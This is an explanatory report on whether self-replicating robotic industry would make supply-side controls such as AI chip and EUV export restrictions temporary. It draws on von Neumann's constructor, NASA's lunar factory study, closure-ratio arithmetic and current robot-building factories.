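# Self-Replicating Industry and the Durability of Supply-Side Controls

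## What is a supply-side control, and why might self-replicating industry end it?

A supply-side control denies someone an input they need, rather than punishing or refusing the final use. Nuclear weapons are the classic case. The basic design of a simple bomb is fairly well known, but enriched uranium and plutonium are very hard to make, so governments that want to stop the spread of bombs monitor the material. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly works this way, because it covers precursor chemicals as well as finished weapons. The most prominent controls today are on advanced computer chips, which companies need in large numbers to train and run the strongest AI systems. The United States tries to keep these chips from Chinese firms.

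All such controls depend on the target being unable to make the input itself, which may not always be the case. Some writers on AI expect that robots will eventually run mines, power plants and factories, including robot factories, without human workers. If such an industry could also make every part it needs, it is hard to see at first what anyone could withhold from its owner. Supply-side controls would then only delay the target, however well governments ran them.

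### The chip supply chain

An AI chip depends on several firms before it reaches a data centre. For years, the American company Nvidia designed most of these chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90 per cent. Design now looks less concentrated, because Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, most of it on chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

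Fabrication, the manufacture of the chip itself, is more concentrated. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relies on EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and feeds it data. Three firms supply this memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had by then reached 10 per cent of the much larger market for memory chips in general, but it does not appear in the high-bandwidth figures.

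An upstream chokepoint is an early stage of a supply chain with so few producers that whoever controls them controls the later stages too. EUV lithography is one of the clearest examples. If ASML does not sell a Chinese chipmaker an EUV machine, that chipmaker cannot make the best chips, or at least not efficiently, and Chinese AI companies have to use fewer or worse ones. There are few enough of these machines that officials worry about individual ones. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary told ASML executives that one EUV system might be operating in China, which the company denied.

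Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned a little over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure doesn't measure how much the controls have achieved, and it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling may have brought in more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, but closing the gap with the big American cloud companies would take millions.

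US policy has been moving both up and down the chip supply chain. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) describes an order to stop Chinese AI companies from using data centres overseas, and a bill, the MATCH Act, that would in effect bar ASML from selling new chipmaking machines to China or servicing the ones already there. China has chokepoints of its own. In 2025 it answered US trade measures with export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many high-technology products need, and European companies also lost supplies. In *The chip war's next battleground* (The Straits Times, 2026), Chris Miller expects AI supply chains, from chipmaking tools to the minerals inside them, to become the main area where the two countries compete.

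### Why control a narrow stage

A government worried about what people do with a technology could forbid the harmful uses, as most product regulation does. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why this might fail for the most capable AI models. First, uses are hard to find. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips in a large data centre, but a copy of the finished model runs on relatively little hardware, and people can share copies online or steal them. Second, the harm may not depend on the size of the use. Someone who gets a model to design a new pathogen needs only one successful session, and can then send the design anywhere.

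The same paper lists four properties that make chips easier to police than copies of software. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a great deal of power, sellers can withhold a physical object from a buyer, officials can count chips and measure their performance, and few firms make them. The last property matters a lot, because a regulator can watch three memory makers and one lithography company far more easily than every user of every model.

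Other technologies have similar chokepoints. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, has pointed to the small number of foundries that process niobium for some quantum devices, and to specialised components in the machines that read and write DNA. In the same article, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, called the moment "a pretty favourable window of opportunity" for controls on computing power. But Sastry and colleagues treat the supply chain's concentration as an empirical fact that could change, and they recommend that governments revisit their controls from time to time.

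### Industry that builds more of itself

Self-replicating industry, as the term is used here, is a set of mines, factories, power plants and robots that together can build another such set without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robotic production might grow, describes many kinds of machine spread over many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The whole collection can reproduce itself, although no single machine in it can. The phrase "self-replicating" tends to suggest a robot that assembles a copy of itself, but the note describes that as unlikely.

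In a sense, the existing economy is already close to self-replicating, because its industries supply one another. Steelmaking needs ore, coal and electricity; machinery needs steel, electronics and plastics; a new factory needs concrete, steel and machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of articles, uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce its own equipment. But as Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, cheap machines have never been enough to expand production without limit, because they need people to run them and people can't be manufactured. AI that could operate machinery as well as a person would remove that limit, since factories could then produce their own workers.

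A self-replicating industry would mostly dig, smelt, pour concrete and cut metal, and making robots would be a small part of its work. In the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates, construction accounts for about 20 per cent of output and machinery for 17 per cent, while robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent.

Automation alone would not end a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. A country could replace all its workers with robots and still have to import the chips inside them. The world's industry as a whole makes everything it needs, but the supply chain for chips runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, and a government can cut it wherever it crosses a border. A country would stop depending on foreign suppliers if its industry reached closure, meaning that it made everything needed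 to build and run a copy of itself. Engineers measure how close a system is to closure with a closure ratio, the share of the copy that the system makes for itself.

### Why it matters how long controls last

Many controls need to hold for only a few years, long enough to keep a lead or negotiate a treaty. Some proposals would require controls to last much longer. One is the long reflection, a period in which humanity would avoid irreversible steps while it works out what to aim for. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both argued for one, and the reference entry *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to perhaps a million years.

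Ord would have this period begin once humanity has secured itself against destruction. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes him as saying that "we will have room to breathe" at that point. But the restraint has to bind everyone for as long as the period lasts. If one group sent self-replicating probes to other stars, for instance, the rest of humanity might never be able to recall them.

Small risks of failure add up over such spans. Suppose, for illustration, that a control has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given year. Its chance of surviving a century is about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in 23,000. A long reflection does not strictly require supply-side controls, since restraint could rest on other things, such as agreement or policing. But current proposals for international agreements on AI rely heavily on control of chips, so it matters whether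 that control would eventually fail.

### The argument that every such control is temporary

Put as a series of steps, the case runs like this:

1. A supply-side control works only while its target cannot make the input, or an adequate substitute for it.
2. A fully closed self-replicating industry makes all its own inputs.
3. It is possible to build such an industry.
4. Once it exists, it grows fast.
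5. Those whom the control targets can obtain it.
6. Therefore every supply-side control is temporary.

Chinese lithography is an example of step 1. Sterling, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, reported in July 2026 that a state-owned firm in Shanghai was leading an effort to mass-produce immersion DUV machines, the generation of lithography below EUV. The plan was to make five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that US controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography". EUV is taking longer. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed a report that Chinese engineers had assembled a prototype that produces extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target was 2028, and a more realistic one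 was 2030. In July 2026 Reuters still described the machine as years from production. An input's replacement time is the time an actor needs, after a cut-off, to make the input itself or find an adequate substitute. For EUV machines, this is evidently many years. If the argument is right, self-replicating industry would eliminate replacement times for every input at once.

Step 2 follows from the definition of closure, but only if the industry is fully closed. An industry that makes 99 per cent of its own mass and imports the rest still depends on a supplier who can refuse to sell. Binder assumes full closure, describing an automated economy that can "produce every input it needs", including workers.

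Binder and Forethought both argue that people could build such an industry if AI becomes able to do the cognitive work that humans do. Binder thinks today's systems are not close to this, but that once they get there, robots will follow fairly directly, because a system that can do any remote job can also operate a machine.

The growth rate is important because a closed industry's seed, the first set of equipment from which it grows, could be far too small to matter to a great power. If capacity doubles about once a year, as Binder roughly calculates, the industry would be a thousand times larger after ten years. With a doubling time of thirty years, the same growth would take three centuries, and a controller would have plenty of time to notice and respond.

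The claim about access in step 5 is as much about politics as engineering. Binder argues that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" and that the profits would tempt someone to allow it. Even if the United States and China both renounced the technology, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that countries that held out would be at a disadvantage, because a country that waived its permitting rules and let automated industry grow at full speed would soon account for most of the world's industry. Both sources discuss whether countries could refrain from automating. The argument above stretches their point to cover states that other countries are actively trying to keep from automating.

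### Three meanings of "temporary"

The conclusion can mean at least three things, depending on who stops needing the controlled input from others.

The controlled good may stop being scarce only for a state that owns a self-replicating industry. If China had one, a Dutch refusal to sell it EUV machines would no longer matter much to China, but the same refusal would still constrain every country without such an industry. A state that gained a self-replicating industry might also impose controls of its own. All of this requires a single target of the controls to reach full closure.

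A wider possibility is that scarcity ends for anyone who obtains a seed, whether a state, a company or some smaller group. Controllers could still withhold the seed, and they might guard it much as they now guard EUV machines. A leak would be more serious, though, because a stolen seed can grow into an industry that makes more seeds, while an EUV machine prints chips but cannot make more EUV machines.

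Or the input may stop being scarce for everyone, because seeds have spread widely or because their owners sell the products to any buyer, so that it can no longer be denied to anyone. The conclusion as worded, that every supply-side control is temporary, seems to need this last meaning, which is also the hardest for step 5 to establish.

How many states escape scarcity matters a lot for something like a long reflection. If only a few do, they could agree to hold back and could keep the seed from the rest of the world. If everyone does, restraint would have to depend on something other than limiting supply.

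## What must a factory make for itself in order to copy itself?

The argument that every supply-side control is temporary assumes an industry with full closure, meaning it imports nothing. It isn't obvious that such an industry is possible even in principle. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it and the equipment to follow that description. If so, machines could only build simpler machines, and an automated industry would fail after a few generations.

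### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that this reasoning is wrong. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book published after his death, described a machine with four components:

- a builder, which reads the description of any machine and assembles that machine from loose parts
- a copier, which duplicates any description
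- a controller, which switches the other two on and off in the right order
- a description of the builder, copier and controller, recorded on a chain of simple pieces that works like punched tape

Reproduction begins when the controller directs the copier to replace the description with two copies. The builder follows one copy, using it up, to assemble a new builder, copier and controller. The controller then attaches the other copy to the new machine and separates that machine from the parent. This leaves the parent without a description, but if the copier makes three copies instead of two, the parent can keep one and both machines can repeat the process.

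Von Neumann's machine uses its description of itself in two ways. The builder follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. This avoids the old objection that a machine containing its own description would also need a description of that description, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in much the same way. Von Neumann also thought there was a threshold of complexity, probably in the millions of simple parts, below which a machine can only make something simpler than itself.

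Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine floats among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts of about a dozen kinds, including switches, girders, artificial muscles and tools for joining and cutting. He left fuel and energy for later. If the parts are complicated enough, self-reproduction becomes trivial. A robot could "reproduce", for example, by inserting the last fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Von Neumann acknowledged that taking the parts as given had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

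Von Neumann proved that a machine can assemble a copy of itself, but his proof leaves open whether any collection of machines of reasonable size can also make the parts. For supply-side controls, making the parts matters more than assembling them, because a factory that can't make its own parts depends on a supplier who could refuse.

### NASA's lunar factory

A NASA summer study in 1980 made the first detailed attempt at the other half. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, was interested in self-replication because it might make large projects in space affordable. Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that an earlier NASA working group had imagined landing 100 tons of equipment on the Moon to make a million tons of solar cells. An ordinary factory of that size would have needed 6,000 years to do this, while one that first made copies of itself would have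 needed less than 20.

A team of four at the summer study then tried to design such a factory, and Freitas and Gilbreath published the result in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). A seed of about 100 tonnes would land on the Moon, unpack itself over a year, and then use lunar soil and sunlight to make another 100 tonnes of its own machinery every year. The team chose both figures in advance as trial values, then estimated the weight of each part to see whether the whole factory could plausibly weigh 100 tonnes.

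| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Radio beacons that let mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements and makes reagents | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Fabrication | Makes parts | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, builds machines and repairs them | 6.1 to 7.2 |
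| Central computer | Coordinates the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Generates power | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1 to 145.6 |

The range of totals includes 100 tonnes, but the team called its numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. The lower total also adds up only without a plant for making electronics. Freitas and Gilbreath list that plant separately at 3 tonnes, while an appendix to the study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, lists it at 7 tonnes. The equipment for making chips was therefore the least certain item in the design, and later writers have tended to regard it as the hardest part.

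### Kinds of closure

The team divided closure into matter, energy and information.

Matter closure means that the factory can turn what it digs up into every substance and part it contains, and can put the parts together. The test for parts closure is to imagine taking the whole factory apart, down to the screws and washers. If the factory can't make every piece, it is not fully self-replicating.

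Energy closure means that the factory can generate enough power, in a usable form, to do all this. It was unclear whether the lunar design would achieve it. Freitas and Zachary (1981), a conference paper from the same study, puts a seed's output at roughly 2 megawatts, with estimates of its needs ranging from about 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. The team thought the lower estimates were more realistic because it had chosen chemical processes that work in solution and need less heat.

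Information closure means the factory can direct its own work. If people on Earth supervised the robots, the factory would be closed in matter but only partly closed in information, and anyone who could cut the radio link could stop it.

A factory can also have the right equipment but too little of it, so the team further asked whether it could make every kind of part (qualitative closure), make enough of each (quantitative closure), and make them fast enough (throughput closure). The appendix on fabrication gives an example of throughput closure. If an average part weighs 100 grams, a 100-tonne seed has about a million parts. To cast them all within a year in batches of 100, a single robot has to finish a batch every 52 minutes, or a part roughly every 30 seconds. The team judged this feasible because most of the parts would have simple shapes or ready-made patterns.

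### Why each new machine can open new gaps

To reach closure, the team proposed that designers start with a draft factory and list everything in it. The designers then ask whether the factory can assemble all its machines, make all the parts for those machines, extract all the materials for those parts and mine the minerals that contain them. They ask similar questions about transport, inspection, storage, repair, control and power. Wherever the answer is no, they add a machine that fills the gap. The new machine's parts go on the list too, and the factory may be unable to make some of them, so the designers repeat the questions until they find no more problems.

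The team's list of required materials grew as it worked out the chemistry. According to the appendix *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the first list held only the materials in the factory itself, such as metals, ceramics, magnetic iron and very pure silicon for electronics. The team chose hydrofluoric acid to separate metals from lunar soil, so the acid had to be added to the list. It attacks ordinary pipes, so the factory also needed special steel or a protective lining. The process yields metal fluorides, and turning those into pure metal takes sodium. Sodium is made by passing a current through molten sodium hydroxide, so that was added too. Boron, which chips need in tiny amounts, required sulphuric acid and calcium chloride. The usual catalysts for making sulphuric acid are platinum and a vanadium compound, both rare on the Moon, so the team substituted pumice, ceramic or iron oxide.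 The list stopped growing at 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 process chemicals.

According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list of parts a factory must make to copy itself stops growing if making each part requires, on average, less than one further part that the factory does not already have. If a draft factory has 1,000 kinds of part and each requires half a new kind on average, the first pass adds 500 kinds, the second adds 250, and the total approaches 2,000. If each requires 0.9 of a new kind, the total approaches 10,000. If the average is one or more, the list keeps growing forever.

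The list of parts that a factory must make to copy itself has to end somewhere, because the world's machines contain a finite number of kinds of part and were themselves made by the world's machines. Freitas and Merkle quote a similar point from the engineer George Friedman, who offers all the factories in the United States as an existence proof. (The world as a whole is a safer example, since American chipmakers now buy their EUV machines from the Netherlands.) But this shows only that an industry as large and varied as the world's can be closed. The team admitted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, which matters a great deal for supply-side controls. Almost anyone could escape their suppliers if the minimum is 100 tonnes, but no single country could if it is close to the size of the world economy, however good its robots were.

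The study did not settle this question. The team could argue that every substance on its list could be made from others on the list. Doing the same rigorously for the parts would have required a complete inventory of the factory. The fabrication appendix estimates that compiling one would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system, while the whole summer study took about 10,000. The team instead argued that four processes could make most common machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs and hoses: plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser cutting. The team itself counted about 300 distinct fabrication techniques in industry. Four may well be enough for bolts and shafts, but the factory would also have to build its own lasers.

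### The last few per cent

People usually cite the study for its estimate that a factory in space could make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needs. The factory would have to import the rest, known as vitamin parts by analogy with the vitamin C that humans must eat because their bodies can't make it. Freitas and Gilbreath mention microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely examples.

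That range may not apply to self-replicating factories, because it came from earlier studies of factories that made particular products in space and did not copy themselves. The team cited those studies but did not derive the figure for its own design. It concluded that complete closure is achievable in principle for self-replicating factories, but that partial closure may make more practical and economic sense in the near term.

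Freitas and Zachary did their own calculation of the raw materials a factory would need. For three mixes of elements, they worked out the extraction ratio, which is the mass of lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram of finished machinery. The mix for the lunar factory had 18 elements. The second had 28 and followed average American use of non-fuel minerals, and the third had all 84 elements that American industry commonly used. With any of these mixes, the factory could obtain over 90 per cent of the necessary mass by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. To obtain all of it, the factory had to process 45 kilograms for the 18-element mix, 1,631 for the 28-element mix and 2,984 for the 84-element mix.

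So the last few per cent can require hundreds of times as much digging as everything before it, because rare elements account for little of the mass but most of the work. The chemistry appendix estimates that a factory that extracted all 84 elements on its own would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest.

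Even the 18-element design had little hydrogen to spare. The factory would process about 4,000 tonnes of soil a year and recover at most 200 kilograms of hydrogen, and its reagents would need all of it. The design allows 5 per cent for leaks, but according to the appendix, a large leak could endanger the whole factory. One suggested remedy is to import small amounts of hydrogen from Earth. These calculations also cover only the supply of elements, and a factory might have all the silicon, boron and phosphorus in a chip but no way of making one.

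NASA never funded the project. Philip Metzger and colleagues later proposed growing a lunar industry in stages so that it would import less over time. Others, however, have looked for a way to avoid most imports from the start.

### Closing the gap with simpler machines

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, thinks a self-replicating machine needs close to 100 per cent closure in matter, energy and information. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Ellery argues that the only way to achieve this is to use fewer kinds of materials, parts and manufacturing processes. If making a component would require a long chain of new equipment, designers should redesign the machine to do without it.

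Chips are the main component that a self-replicating factory would have to do without. A modern chip plant costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 complex processes, and Ellery considers it "totally infeasible" to include one in a self-replicating system. The factory would instead use vacuum tubes, the glass or ceramic devices that early computers used as switches. They are bulky but simple to build, and they can last a long time. One in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours between 1935 and 1961. Ellery would also replace general-purpose computers with small circuits that imitate networks of neurons, each circuit built for a particular task. A desktop robot with only two such artificial neurons was able to steer around obstacles.

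The rest of the design reuses a few components in as many places as possible. Different iron alloys would serve for structures, cutting tools, wiring and magnets. Electric motors would drive the lathes, drills, pumps, vehicles and printers, because most of these machines are essentially motors in different arrangements. For power, the design replaces solar cells with mirrors that would heat a metal surface until it gave off electrons. Vacuum tubes work in roughly the same way, so the same manufacturing methods could supply both electronics and power.

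The design needs nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium, which are scarce in lunar soil. Ellery hopes to find them where metallic asteroids struck the Moon, but the deposits may not be usable. Sodium and chlorine are also scarce, so the design would import them as ordinary salt and recycle them. Ellery presents this as a deliberate safeguard, since whoever supplied the salt could prevent uncontrolled replication.

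The experiments so far are much more modest than the design. Ellery's group 3D-printed plastic parts for an early motor, but their rough surfaces caused too much friction, so the group made the next version from metal by conventional means. For a later motor, it printed the steel layers of the core in one piece, joined by struts that would let unwanted currents flow between them. As of 2016, the group had not printed an electronic circuit. In *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, Ellery (2025) reported making aluminium wire for 3D printing from imitation lunar soil in the laboratory. This is progress, but the process relies on hydrochloric acid, which contains chlorine, one of the elements that the earlier design would import.

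If Ellery is right, near-complete closure is possible with much less equipment than the world economy has, but performance would be considerably worse. This affects the argument about controls in two ways.

An industry that makes everything it needs to copy itself may still not make what its owner wants. Von Neumann's builder could make any machine that its parts allowed, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that a factory that only needs to copy itself can be much less capable. An industry of iron, motors and vacuum tubes could in principle be fully closed and still be unable to produce advanced AI chips. Its owner would no longer depend on foreigners for machinery but would remain just as exposed to controls on chips.

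A self-replicating industry would rely on AI in place of workers, and that AI runs on advanced chips. It seems very unlikely that it could run on vacuum tubes instead. To keep using the AI, the industry would have to make or import the chips. If it gave them up to achieve matter closure, it might lose information closure and need people, or computers elsewhere, to direct it.

### What an import limit does to growth

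Suppose, then, that an industry makes nearly everything and imports a small remainder. How much power does this leave the supplier?

Let *C* be the closure ratio by mass, so that each tonne of new machinery contains (1 − *C*) tonnes of vitamin parts. If the industry can import *F* tonnes of these parts a year, it can build at most *F*/(1 − *C*) tonnes of machinery a year, however many robots, mines and power plants it has. Machinery also wears out. If a fraction *d* of it needs replacing each year, an industry with *M* tonnes of machinery loses *dM* tonnes a year. While imports are what holds it back, its capacity changes at the rate

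d*M*/d*t* = *F*/(1 − *C*) − *dM*

Growth stops when the industry needs all its new machinery to replace what has worn out. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the ceiling:

*M*max = *F*/((1 − *C*)*d*)

An industry with a closure ratio of 0.99 that can import 1 tonne of vitamin parts a year can build at most 100 tonnes of machinery a year. If it loses a tenth of its machinery annually, it can never exceed 1,000 tonnes in total. Raising the closure ratio to 0.999 increases both limits tenfold. The last column of the table shows how much new machinery one stockpiled tonne of vitamin parts would support.

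| Closure ratio | Most it can build per year (tonnes) | Ceiling (tonnes) | New machinery per stockpiled tonne (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 250 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The limit doesn't matter while imports cover everything the industry can build. Until then it can grow exponentially, since more machines build more machines. NASA's 100-tonne seed, for example, would build its own mass every year. With a closure ratio of 0.99 and 1 tonne of imports a year, the limit would apply immediately. With a ratio of 0.999, the seed could grow about tenfold first. Once the limit applied, extra robots would no longer speed up construction, and wear would gradually stop growth.

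The supplier of any essential import can cap the industry's size. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent closure raises the cap, but only full closure removes it. If the supplier cuts off the import completely and the industry has no stockpile, the industry's capacity shrinks by a tenth a year and halves in about seven years.

But the same arithmetic helps anyone trying to get around the control. According to Freitas and Merkle, Friedman noted that 96 per cent closure would cut the mass that a lunar project has to ship from Earth by a factor of 25. He was thinking about the cost of transport, but a smuggler or a stockpiler would get the same advantage. At a closure ratio of 0.999, one tonne of vitamin parts, which would fit in a van, supports 1,000 tonnes of new machinery. Maintaining an industry of that size would take 100 kilograms a year, so the same tonne would last ten years. If the owner could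 learn to make the missing parts in less time than that, the cut-off would achieve very little.

Smuggling gets harder as the industry grows, because the quantity of parts it needs grows in proportion. At the same closure ratio and wear rate, an industry with a billion tonnes of machinery would need 100,000 tonnes of vitamin parts a year just to replace what wore out. Scale already limits chip smuggling into China, where smugglers bring in far fewer chips than Chinese firms would need to catch up with the largest American companies. A supply-side control on a nearly closed industry might therefore work quite well against a great power that wanted to multiply its industrial output, but badly against a small group that wanted a few thousand tonnes of machinery.

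Recycling would weaken the control further. In the formula, vitamin parts are lost when a machine wears out, but a chip may well outlast the motor it controls. If the industry recovers half of its vitamin parts from scrapped machines, the ceiling doubles. If it recovers all of them, there is no ceiling, although it still can't add more than *F*/(1 − *C*) tonnes a year.

### Closure by mass, by number and by value

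The meaning of a 99 per cent closure ratio depends on what one counts. Suppose a 100-tonne seed has a million parts of 1,000 kinds, which is about what the NASA team assumed, and can make everything except ten kinds of chip and sensor. The seed contains 2,000 of these chips and sensors, each weighing 5 grams and costing $500, and everything else in it costs $4 million. The prices are invented for the example.

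| What one counts | Imported share | Closure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 10 kg of 100 tonnes | 99.99% |
| Number of parts | 2,000 of 1 million | 99.8% |
| Kinds of part | 10 of 1,000 | 99% |
| Value | $1 million of $5 million | 80% |

Every row describes the same seed, which cannot copy itself if the imports stop. Mass is the right measure for questions about shipping, smuggling and stockpiling, and it usually gives the highest figure, because the hardest parts to make tend to be light. Value gives a better idea of how much an importer pays its suppliers. The number of kinds gives some idea of how much engineering remains, but it can also mislead. Freitas and Merkle cite Friedman's observation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips. They put the ratio at roughly 35,000 to one, so closing a gap of 10 kilograms could mean adding more machinery than the seed contains.

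None of these averages shows which import limits the industry's growth. Each essential import has its own limit, and the industry can grow only as far as the tightest one allows. Extra ball bearings can't make up for a shortage of chips. One could find how much power a particular supplier has by applying the formula to its product alone, with *F* as the amount available each year and (1 − *C*) replaced by the amount needed per tonne of machinery.

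Some essential inputs have no mass. If a factory made all its parts but depended on an AI system running on a foreign company's computers, its closure ratio would be 100 per cent by mass, but the company could still shut it down. However, a single stolen copy of the software could run any number of factories that had their own computers, whereas a stolen chip supports only a fixed amount of machinery.

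## How close has any industry come to making all its own parts?

Nobody has built a factory that makes all its own parts. Some machines can make a good share of their parts, and others can assemble copies of themselves from ready-made parts. Since September 2026, two Chinese companies have advertised factories in which robots build robots. The robots there mostly do assembly, which von Neumann thought might be the less important half of the problem of self-replication.

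### A printer that prints half of itself

RepRap, short for "replicating rapid prototyper", is a 3D printer that can print many of its own parts. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project in 2005 and gave the designs away. The printer melts plastic thread and lays it down in layers, a method good enough for making the brackets, corner pieces and gears that hold the machine together. In 2008 the first version printed the plastic parts for a second printer, which was soon printing parts for a third.

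The early models printed about half of their own parts by number, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner had to buy the rest, including steel rods, motors, bearings, belts, a heated nozzle, circuit boards and the plastic thread. The owner also had to assemble the printer.

Bowyer did not see this as a failure. He compared RepRap to a flower, which relies on insects to reproduce and gives them nectar in return. People would assemble the printers because the printers made useful things. Bowyer's team estimated that there were about 4,500 printers after two and a half years. So a machine can spread quickly at a low closure ratio, as long as the missing parts are cheap and nobody withholds them. Cutting off the supply of motors or circuit boards would have stopped RepRap.

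Most of the cheap 3D printers descended from RepRap print a smaller share of their own parts than it did, because their metal frames and moulded parts are cheaper to buy than to print. A low closure ratio may therefore reflect cost rather than a technical limit.

### Robots that assemble copies from modules

Some laboratory robots can copy themselves without a person assembling the copy, but only if they start with very complicated parts. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot from four identical cubes, each 10 centimetres wide. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other, and contains a motor, a small processor and electromagnets that grip the next cube. The robot bends down, picks up a loose cube, puts it in place and goes back for another. In about two and a half minutes, it builds a second robot that can do the same.

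The researchers supplied the cubes at fixed points within the robot's reach. The robot does all the assembly but makes none of the parts, so its closure ratio is zero. It is much like the robot that only inserts the last fuse, except that it places four cubes instead of one fuse. A group at Johns Hopkins University had earlier built a similar Lego robot that pushed a few large pieces together. Both experiments show that machines can perform the final step of self-replication, which few people now doubt.

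### Factories where robots build robots

UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, started production at a new plant in the southern city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. The plant has a stated capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year, and the company claims that it "fully realises" a model of robots building robots. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, describes how the work is organised:

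- UBTech's own Cruzr robots unload, stack and carry materials.
- Robotic arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and "power-assist manipulators" all play a part in final assembly.
- Each finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests and a visual inspection from every angle.
- Driverless vehicles and forklifts take it to an automated warehouse.
- Software that UBTech developed with Siemens schedules the work, distributes materials and monitors quality.

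People probably still do some of the assembly. A power-assist manipulator normally takes the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into place, and the plant's robotic arms are of a type that can work safely next to people. The stated output also looks more like that of a factory working ordinary days than one that never stops. At the line's advertised speed of one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or one eight-hour shift on roughly 210 days. The same line could make five times as many if it ran around the clock, but UBTech may not have enough orders for that.

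None of the equipment in Kanchwala's account makes motors, gears, batteries or chips. These seem to arrive from outside, and the Cruzr robots unload them. The scheduling software also comes at least partly from outside.

The Chinese carmaker XPENG makes a similar claim about its humanoid robot, IRON. Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) reports that automated production has begun, but "automated" could mean anything from robots carrying trays between workers to a factory with no workers. XPENG also depends on another company for at least one essential part, because it designs its own AI processors but has no chip plant to manufacture them.

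An earlier plant, run by the Japanese company Fanuc, has used robots to assemble industrial robots since 2001 and can run for weeks without supervision. Fanuc also makes its own motors and controllers, so it is closer to making all its own parts than a plant that only does assembly. But it buys precision gears from specialist suppliers and, like other robot makers, it buys its chips.

More is known about the parts in Optimus, the humanoid robot that the American carmaker Tesla is developing. On an earnings call in July, Tesla (2026) said that it could buy many parts for its cars from existing suppliers, but that for Optimus "there is no supply chain", as its chief executive, Elon Musk, put it. Tesla has therefore had to make many parts itself or persuade suppliers to start making them. It designs the circuit boards, but suppliers fabricate them. TSMC and Samsung are building plants that will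 supply the AI chips, Micron has set aside memory for Tesla, and Panasonic is expanding its production of battery cells.

Musk wants Tesla to do more of its own chipmaking. He expects the supply of AI chips to limit Optimus production unless Tesla builds Terafab, a very large chip plant. A smaller development plant in Austin would make the masks that carry chip patterns, produce processors and memory, and package and test them in one building. Tesla has already ordered equipment for it from other companies. If the plan works, Tesla will depend less on TSMC and more on the companies that make chipmaking tools. The NASA team ran into the same difficulty with its lunar factory.

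### Which parts would run out first

An industry that uses robots to assemble robots still has to buy as many parts as before, and more if the robots speed up production. How many robots could the world's suppliers support?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots) and 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing because the robots could not yet do much useful work.

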